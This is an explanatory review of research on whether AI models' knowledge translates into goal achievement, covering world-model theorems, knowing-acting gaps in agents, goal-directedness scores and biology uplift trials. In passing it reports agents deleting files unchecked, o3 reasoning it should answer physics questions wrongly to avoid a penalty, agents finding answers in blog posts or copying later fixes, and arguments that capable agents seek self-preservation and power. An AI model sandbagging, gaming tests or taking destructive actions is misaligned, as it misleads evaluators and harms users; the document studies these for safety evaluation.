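In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring steering by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one the agent got. The score in bits is −log₂ of that share. Suppose a month in the incubator could end in 1,024 equally weighted ways, and only four, including the actual outcome, are at least as good as what the agent achieved. The share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the agent steered by 8 bits. An outcome picked at random would score 1 bit or more half the time.

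The steering score depends on what the agent is trying to do. If its goal had been to kill the cells, the same healthy flask would score almost zero. Similarly, two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war work towards opposite results. Excellent forecasters with the same information, however, arrive at similar probabilities whatever their goals. A knowledge test therefore needs only an answer key, but a goal-achievement test also needs somebody to pick the goal. A model pursuing a different goal may score badly on that test even if it steers well.

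Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put achievement at the centre of their definition. In 2007 they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find K for every environment.

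The formula has no separate term for knowledge. A quiz is one more environment, where correct answers earn reward, and anything else an agent knows raises its score only if it helps the agent earn reward in some environment. The definition leaves open whether an agent could score highly without understanding its environments.

### Why general agents must contain a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent could achieve goals without an internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model and the agent can react to it directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a broad class of agents cannot achieve their goals without such a model.

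Their environment has a finite list of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. The agent sees the state exactly, and it can always get from any state to any other. That last assumption is strong. It fails if a cell culture dies and the agent can't start a new one, or if defenders lock an intruder out permanently. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with limited error.

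The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. A goal can be a state to reach now, next or eventually, a chain of such subgoals, or a choice between chains. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

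The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable P(success)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If the failure rate δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, a robot might face an incubator door that opens with probability 0.7 when it pulls the handle. The researchers don't know that number, but they can ask what the robot would do first for any goal they choose.

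1. They offer the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can press a green button and then, in ten pulls of the handle, open the door at most k times. Or it can press a red button and open the door more than k times. The buttons only record which alternative the robot has chosen.
2. The robot can't change the odds of each pull, so its best chance at either alternative comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in ten tries.
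3. The researchers raise k one step at a time. At k = 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance and "at most six" has 35%, so a competent robot presses red. At k = 7 the chances are 38% and 62%, so it presses green.
4. The switch at seven marks the median number of openings, which always lies close to the number of tries times the probability. Seven divided by ten gives 0.7.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 still has to switch at seven. At a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate is less precise. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the researchers get a complete world model without looking inside the robot or watching it move.

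Richens and colleagues state the error of the estimate P̂ as follows, for any depth n above 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pulls of the handle correspond to a depth of 21, since each pull adds two subgoals and the button adds one. For the door, with P = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 21 (10 pulls) | Depth 201 (100 pulls) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.048 |
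| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.145 |

The bottom row is for a very poor agent, which may reach only a tenth of the best possible success rate. Even so, the bound shrinks as the goals get longer, so an agent that keeps this level of success on very long goals must have a very accurate model.

Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 100, the error bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0105, which is larger than the probability. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the requirement. This gap matters for catastrophic risks, which may depend on an unlikely step.

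Richens and colleagues also tried the method on small simulated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. At a goal depth of 100, the average error of the extracted model fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked on average. The researchers had built an explicit world model into every agent, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such a model from behaviour, but not that an agent without one would learn it.

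The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses its world model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They prove only that the policy encodes such a model.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem doesn't hold for an agent that pursues only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If pulling opens a door 70% of the time and pushing opens it 40% of the time, the agent pulls, and it would do the same if the figures were 7% and 4%.

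Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from an agent like this. If every action leads to s′ with the same probability, every choice is optimal, so the agent's behavior is compatible with any value of that probability from 0 to 1. Longer goals rule this out because the agent has to compare a series of attempts with an alternative, and the better choice depends on the actual probability.

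Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies agents that bet on whether an event will happen. A single even bet reveals only which side of 50% the agent's behaviour favours, even if the agent always bets correctly. If testers offer the same event against lotteries with different chances of winning, the point where the agent changes its bet reveals the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect betting, Nayebi's bound on the typical error is 0.05. So a knowledge test can reveal much more by asking for probabilities than by asking for the best option.

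### Randomness and hidden states

AI agents built on language models break two of the 2025 theorem's assumptions, because they usually choose their actions partly at random and they see only what their tools return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some loss of precision. For the incubator door with δ = 0.1, the new error bound is about 0.34 for ten pulls and 0.07 for a hundred.

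The extended theorem also requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the red and green buttons by tossing a coin would always get at least half of the best possible success rate, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

Cifuentes admits that the result for hidden states is odd. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can satisfy one without noticing. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal while knowing nothing about how that world works.

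Nayebi's results fit the usual situation of an AI agent better, because they concern bets on future observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't generally reveal the mechanism. But it does require memory and the ability to predict the observations the agent's success depends on. For example, if two flasks look identical today but one spent last night outside the incubator, an agent that has to make confident and opposite predictions about them must remember which is which.

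Nayebi's theorem also requires good performance only on average over the tested tasks, not on every task. This is more realistic, because real agents often do well at most tasks and fail completely at a few. But what an agent must know then depends on the mix of tasks in the test. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent understands something its tasks never required.

### Success in a few places

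The breadth these theorems assume is hard to find in practice. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses each action using only the current state and the goal can't stay within any fixed failure rate if goals can be arbitrarily long. Errors accumulate. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate at each step achieves only about 5% of it after 300 independent steps.

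Lu and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know if it succeeds at only some goals. They conclude that its success shows only that it knows the particular transitions those goals test. They demonstrated this in a simulated maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, the agent found the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the same agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

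Their test is difficult to apply in practice because the evaluator needs the true transition probabilities, or good estimates of them, before starting. An evaluator can get those for a maze or a simulated network, but perhaps nobody has them for the steps of an unfamiliar laboratory process.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that agents which carry out instructions in ordinary language across many tasks must have partial world models, covering the actions relevant to what the user wants. It also reports that in tabletop robotics tasks, planning with such a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because the extra knowledge about the table made the search for a good action slower and less successful.

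### What a correct world model leaves out

That finding suggests why understanding doesn't guarantee achievement, and chess is a clearer example. The rules of chess are a perfect world model, and they fit on a page. Anyone who has read them can predict exactly what each move does to the board, yet most people who know the rules play badly. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves, counting both players', means considering 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. Playing well requires an efficient way to search these lines, which the rules don't provide.

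In principle, an agent with a perfect model of its environment, a goal and unlimited computing power can find the best policy. Real agents have limited computing power and usually an imperfect model, so they can plan badly even where their knowledge is right.

A model that understands a task may also lack the memory, physical control or goal needed to achieve it. A model that forgets on day 12 what it added to the flask on day 3 will make poor choices, however well it understands cells. The OpenAI coding agent lacked control of its robot arm at the incubator door. A weather model can forecast a flood accurately but does nothing about it, because it has no goal.

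Richens and colleagues note that their procedure could miss an agent's accurate world model if the agent fails at its goals because of planning errors. A method that examines the agent's internal workings might still find that knowledge. Failure on a goal-achievement test is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and experiments on language models have found cases where a model knows the right action but doesn't take it.

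However, the separation is less clear for language models than for chess rules. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats world models and policies as distinct but closely related, because both are forms of prediction. A world model predicts what will follow from an action, and a policy predicts which action to take in a situation. Text written by people often describes both what they do and what happens as a result, so a model that learns to continue an engineer's account of a repair learns something about how the machine behaves and something about what engineers do next.

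### Is a system that only predicts safer?

If an AI can predict events without steering them, a developer might try to build a system that only predicts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the data, and another would use them to answer questions with an explicit measure of uncertainty.

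Bengio and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and gain power, since both help it succeed. People also struggle to specify goals without loopholes, and an agent may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. A predictor that learns only to explain a fixed body of data gets no reward for changing the world. Bengio and colleagues would add further precautions, such as having the system forecast an election as if its forecast would have no effect, so that it couldn't make its own prediction come true.

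*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero and several universities, develops this into a formal safety argument. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses a prediction. The training data also separates facts from people's statements about them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The predictor treats this as evidence that the company made the announcement, and must infer separately whether the product is safe.

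Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can build a very powerful predictor that doesn't steer. To predict the physical world well, a system sometimes has to discover new physics, which means designing an experiment and revising it if, say, its magnets are too weak. Even choosing which line of thought to pursue next is a kind of steering.

This seems right, but it doesn't mean that prediction and steering must improve at the same rate. Much of the recent progress in steering came from training aimed specifically at steering. A developer could probably keep improving a model's ability to weigh evidence while leaving its planning at or below the human level, and use it for limited questions, such as which of several safety methods is most likely to work. It's much less clear whether a developer could limit planning this way in a system that had to make discoveries on the scale of nuclear physics.

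A simpler objection is that somebody else can add the steering. A short program could list some possible actions, query the predictor for how likely each one is to lead to the goal, carry out the best and repeat. Looking three steps ahead with ten options at each step takes 1,000 queries. Thirty steps would take 10³⁰, so this method can't plan far. But the program could also query the predictor for what an expert would do next, which Zhu's account suggests is just another prediction. The answer would then replace most of the search. A human user can do the same without a program, by asking the predictor for advice and following it.

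The proposal's supporters accept that people can use the predictor this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows for agents built around it, in which outside software supplies the agency and guardrails limit it. Bengio and colleagues want to use the predictor itself as a guardrail, estimating the harm an agent's proposed action would cause so that the system can block it. In *AI Safety*, the example is installing a software patch. An attacker could use the same estimates to choose the most harmful option. The safety argument, if it works, covers goals that arise inside the predictor but not goals that a user brings to it.

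### What evaluators can infer

An evaluator who sees a model succeed at many different long tasks in a field can infer that it knows a good deal about that field, even if no one has tested that knowledge directly. But the theorems require a large number of tasks. In the toy world with 20 states and 5 actions, checking every possible transition ten times would take about 20,000 goals, so a suite with a few dozen tasks is narrow by comparison.

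Success at one task supports a much weaker conclusion. A model that completes a single simulated experiment may have learned only the few transitions that experiment involves, and may fail if a reagent runs out. This may still be enough to cause concern about a particular threat, since an attacker needs only one route to work. Lu and colleagues observe that success often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website. An evaluator with a threat model would therefore learn more from testing the bottleneck step many times, under varied conditions, than from one complete run that happens to succeed.

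Low knowledge scores can rule out broad achievement, which is the logic behind Anthropic's phrase "necessary but not sufficient". The theorems only partly support this logic, because they concern knowledge that an agent's choices reveal, and an agent may act on knowledge it can't put into words. A poor score on written questions would be more reassuring if the model also chose badly when it had to act on the same facts.

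An evaluator can't tell from a high knowledge score alone what it would take to supply the missing search, memory, tools and goal. When a model gives good advice on a task its user can physically carry out, the user already supplies the goal and does the physical work. But somebody would have to build the rest for a model that had to act alone for weeks, and the only direct way to find out how hard that is would be to try it.

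## How do knowing and doing separate inside a model?

Several research teams have asked language models about a situation and then had them act in it. The models often act badly even when they can state the relevant facts correctly. Other experiments have found that models can succeed at a task while poorly understanding the environment, until something unexpected happens.

### Three tests of the same risk

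*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three tests built from the same 328 records of AI agents doing something risky with simulated software tools. In one scenario, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

- In the knowledge test, the model reads a short summary of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
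- In the identification test, it answers the same question about the full record, with all the instructions, actions and results.
- In the execution test, the record stops just before the risky step and the model carries on as the agent. Another model grades the safety of its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

All nine models passed at least 98.5% of the knowledge tests, but they averaged 78.2% on identification and 13.3% on execution. The table shows results for four of these models and for two attempts to improve their behaviour.

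| Model | States the risk | Spots it in a record | Avoids it when acting | Avoids it with safety instructions | Avoids it with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Every case is risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on both question tests. The cases also come from runs in which an agent had already done something unsafe, so they are situations where agents tend to go wrong.

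The last two columns are more informative. The checker is a second copy of the same model that reviews each proposed action and sends risky ones back. It adds no knowledge, yet it raised Claude's pass rate from 18.3% to 79.6%. In many of their failures, the agents had the knowledge they needed but had to be prompted to use it. An evaluator who sees a model fail at a dangerous task should therefore check whether it would succeed with a page of instructions or a second copy of itself, because an attacker could add either one.

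### Right reasoning, wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with a known best strategy. A model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a set of coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average, so the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

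A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by giving a larger bonus to buttons the player has pressed less often. In the paper's worked examples, a button's score is its average reward plus √(1/n), where n is the number of times the player has pressed it. A green button with an average of 0.54 after four presses scores 1.04, and a red one with an average of 1.13 after three presses scores 1.71. The algorithm picks any untried button before either of these.

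The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when its reasoning was correct, it chose that button only 21% of the time. It mostly chose the "greedy" option, the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of the time according to the paper's results, 64% according to its introduction).

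Most of this gap seems to arise because the model didn't try every button on its own. When the researchers made it try each one once at the start, it came close to UCB's performance, choosing well among the options it had seen.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 with reinforcement learning. The models reasoned in writing before acting, and were rewarded according to the results of their actions. Training narrowed the gap between the reward both versions collected and what they would have got by always pressing the best button, and the 2B version explored more. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, training raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. The team also tried a form of training that needs less compute, because it adjusts only a small set of added weights, on the 9B and 27B models,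 but found that it didn't improve their decisions enough.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the button test with three buttons. When their reasoning was correct, Qwen 2.5 7B chose correctly 41.6% of the time and the 7B model trained for the paper did so 50.3%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so neither model made much use of its reasoning.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

In October, Li, Krishnan and Padman ran a larger comparison, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), with 18 systems and 19,663 situations. Most of the situations came from simulated households and text games, and the rest from customer service, web browsing and coding. For each one, they asked the model factual questions, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked, and separately had it choose the next action from a list. Most of the systems were fast models that choose without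 writing any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 served as a reasoning model for comparison.

GPT-6.1 chose a correct action 88.4% of the time. It acted wrongly in about 10% of situations when it had answered every factual question correctly, and in about 30% when it had answered at least one incorrectly. Factual mistakes roughly tripled the risk of a bad action, yet the model still usually acted correctly after making one. Of its wrong choices, 85% came in situations where it had every fact right, largely because those situations made up 94.3% of the total.

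A model that answers factual questions correctly but then acts wrongly hasn't necessarily failed to use its knowledge, because the questions may have left out something the decision depended on. Li and colleagues therefore propose checking whether any two situations have the same factual answers but call for different actions. If they do, the answers aren't enough to determine the right action. They generated new situations with no such pairs and looked at models that could read all the facts, and could also choose perfectly when given only the facts. These models' accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to read the situation and choose an action in a single step. When a short program combined each model's own factual answers into an action, the action was right 96% to 100% of the time.

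This is the clearest evidence of a gap between knowing and doing. The model lacked only a few lines of code, which should worry anyone who takes comfort from a model's failure to act. On the more realistic household tasks, what the model lacked was harder to supply. Telling one fast system what to aim for next improved its choices by 16 points, while giving it extra facts improved them by at most 5.

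Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for the gap in a model's internal activity. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small text maze where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the model's activations where it was and whether it had the key. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much less value each action had than the best action for the position the probes had read. The average difference was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

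The drop fits the other studies, but the figures are shaky because the inferred values predicted the model's immediate choices only 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model chose to move in a direction blocked by a wall, but correctly reported that the wall was there when asked separately.

### Measuring whether a model uses its skills

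Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this kind of gap into a score. They break a task into sub-skills, test the model on each one alone, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. They compare this prediction with what the model actually achieves:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

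A score of 1 means the model used everything it had, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15.0 cm on average, and the best pair makes 17.0 cm. Suppose the simulation predicts towers of 16.8 cm for a model, based on its errors when measuring is its only job. If its real towers average 16.35 cm, it gains 1.35 cm over random choice instead of the predicted 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.35/1.8, or 0.75. A model that measures less accurately and has a predicted height of 16.0 cm scores 1 if its towers average 16.0 cm, even though they are lower.

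Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Taking sixteen readings would cut the typical error to a quarter of that from a single reading, but Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them.

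The method assumes that a model understands how the sub-skills fit together, since otherwise a low score could mean poor planning. It also assumes that short tasks demand less persistence than long ones. If both assumptions hold, the predicted score estimates what a more persistent successor could do without learning anything new, which makes it useful in its own right for evaluating dangerous capabilities.

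Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that no such score can be objective, because it measures how well the observer's formal model fits the system. A mouse wandering through a maze with no cheese looks the same whether or not it wants cheese, since every path is equally good for a mouse that does. Goals can also be more or less specific, and the same tennis match can fit a player who wants to win or one who wants to win by a wide margin.

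The tower task has the same problem. Training may have taught a model to finish quickly. Its goal might then be a fairly tall tower built with few measurements, and measuring each block once would be full effort towards that goal. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measure effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard think that correcting for capability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory resolve some of their own puzzles, but not the question of which goal to test.

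Their objection is strong against attempts to identify a model's actual goals, but weaker against dangerous-capability tests, where the evaluator chooses the goal based on a threat model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that successful behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems improve, so it adds evidence from inside the model to study the model's actual goals.

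### Good directions from a bad map

A score can also overstate what a model understands. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, without ever showing them a map. One model, trained on the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, gave the shortest route for 97% of new pairs.

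The researchers suspected that checking for legal turns was too easy a test. They illustrated this with a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether the models accepted the same continuations after different routes to the same place. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1, and a model trained on random routes scored 0.50. The maps the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

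The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of trips that stayed valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The second row understates the effect of detours, because most trips probably had none. The training trips were about 40 steps long, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of trips would include one. If the test trips were similar, nearly every trip with a detour failed.

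Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later found an accurate map inside one of the two models, the one trained on random wandering. They could read the taxi's current position from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited this internal position to a spot next to the destination, the model usually made the correct last turn from there, so it was using the map. It failed because it lost track of its position, mostly on long trips when the destination was still far away. Strengthening the internal signal for its position raised its success on a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

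That explanation does not apply to the shortest-route model, in which only 12.7% of intersections met the same standard. The model did have something like a compass pointing towards the destination. Together with familiar routes, that may be enough to get there as long as nothing goes wrong.

Training also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that Vafa and colleagues trained on their data for only one pass, which is generally too little for performance to level off. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several steps ahead had more consistent maps and handled detours better.

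These results are consistent with the theorem that general agents contain world models, which covers only agents with a limited failure rate on every goal up to some length. Reaching an address after a wrong turn is one of those goals, and the shortest-route model nearly always fails at it, so the theorem doesn't cover that model. The model trained on random wandering achieves far more of these goals and does have a map, as the theorem would suggest. Its main weakness is losing track of its location, which the original theorem assumes the agent can always see.

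### What the logs add to the score

Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from the final score alone. Without detours, both taxi models score 99%. An agent that misunderstands a task and one that understands it but stops measuring too early can both score zero. To tell them apart, evaluators need to look at the intermediate steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects examples of what evaluators find this way.

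Some passing results overstate what a model can do. In hacking exercises that require finding a secret string, agents have found the string in blog posts about the exercise. Coding agents have copied the correct fix from a software project's later history. On SWE-Bench, a popular programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions.

Failures can be just as misleading. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raises scores by more than 10%. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. After reviewing logs from an airline customer-service test set, researchers concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading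 agents could succeed in all five of five attempts.

Logs are good evidence of what an agent did and which information it had looked at, but weaker evidence of why it acted. The fast models that Li and colleagues tested produce no written reasoning. Even when a model reasons in writing, the text may lag behind the decision. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text stated a clear decision, the statement came a median of 523 tokens after the preference had settled.

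### Exploring first, scoring later

A test can also be designed to separate understanding from success. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment with no goal and no reward, and can reset it as often as it wants. When it decides it is ready, it moves to an altered version of the environment with a specific goal, and is scored only on its performance there. The agent knows in advance what kind of test to expect but not the details, so it can't just practise the answer.

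The AutumnBench benchmark tests agents in 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and simple games. Each world has three tests, in which the agent must fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement. An agent that can predict a world but can't reach a target in it probably has a problem with planning. One that fails all three tests may never have learned how the world works, and a record of its exploration can help show why.

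The researchers tested 517 people and five leading models from 2025, and the people did better on all three kinds of test. The comparison favours people somewhat, since the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model got one attempt. The models are also well behind today's, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The more interesting difference is that people used about an eighth of their actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and watch, while no model used more than 7% for the two combined. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. This resembles Gemma's tendency not to try new buttons.

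An evaluator could use the same design for a simulated cell culture. After a virtual month of experiments, the model would have to predict the effect of a new nutrient, detect that the incubator was running too warm, and keep the cells alive anyway. The simulation would take more work to build than a quiz or a single scored run, and it would still have to be accurate. But a model that had only memorised a good protocol would probably fail once the incubator's temperature drifted, as the taxi model did after one wrong turn.

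## Do high biology scores mean that people succeed in the laboratory?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That summer, a research nonprofit called Active Site gave o3 and similar models to beginners in a real laboratory. These beginners finished the work no more often than beginners who had only the internet, although the models seem to have helped with parts of it.

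### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* came from the Boston area, and most were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

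The five tasks involve skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the only virus the participants made was harmless. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The researchers scored physical results. In cell culture, for example, participants had to thaw human cells and move them to fresh dishes three times, with at least 85% alive after the second and third moves. The staff who measured the samples didn't know which group they came from.

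The rates for single tasks in this table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
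| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers chose the last row as their main measure before the trial began. Four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks.

The largest gap was in cell culture. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and less likely to arise by chance, but excluding people who dropped out can bias a comparison. The model users also succeeded about six days sooner.

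The researchers then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of cloning. But the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a single early lead is counted several times. An analysis of how far each person got puts the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Much of the benefit seems to have come from getting people started.

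### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so small chance differences could have reversed the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

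However, only four of the 77 people in the trial's model group succeeded, which makes a true success rate much above 13% implausible. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, which would have meant about 31 successes in the model group. So mid-2025 models didn't enable most beginners to do this work in eight weeks.

The models may still have doubled people's small chance of completing the core tasks. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would matter if many people might attempt something dangerous, because it would roughly double the expected number who succeed.

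Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than one that was. On these estimates, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a benefit much above 2.6-fold is unlikely.

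### Similar models, tested on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The researchers scored their answers and digital work. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered written questions, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did longer tasks under only one of these conditions.

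With models, the novices' accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Their odds of being right, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this ratio of odds as if it were a ratio of accuracy ("4.16× more accurate"), and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats that wording.

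On the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of written troubleshooting questions, people with little or no training in biology scored 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them. The second score is higher than the 0.222 that specialists averaged without models.

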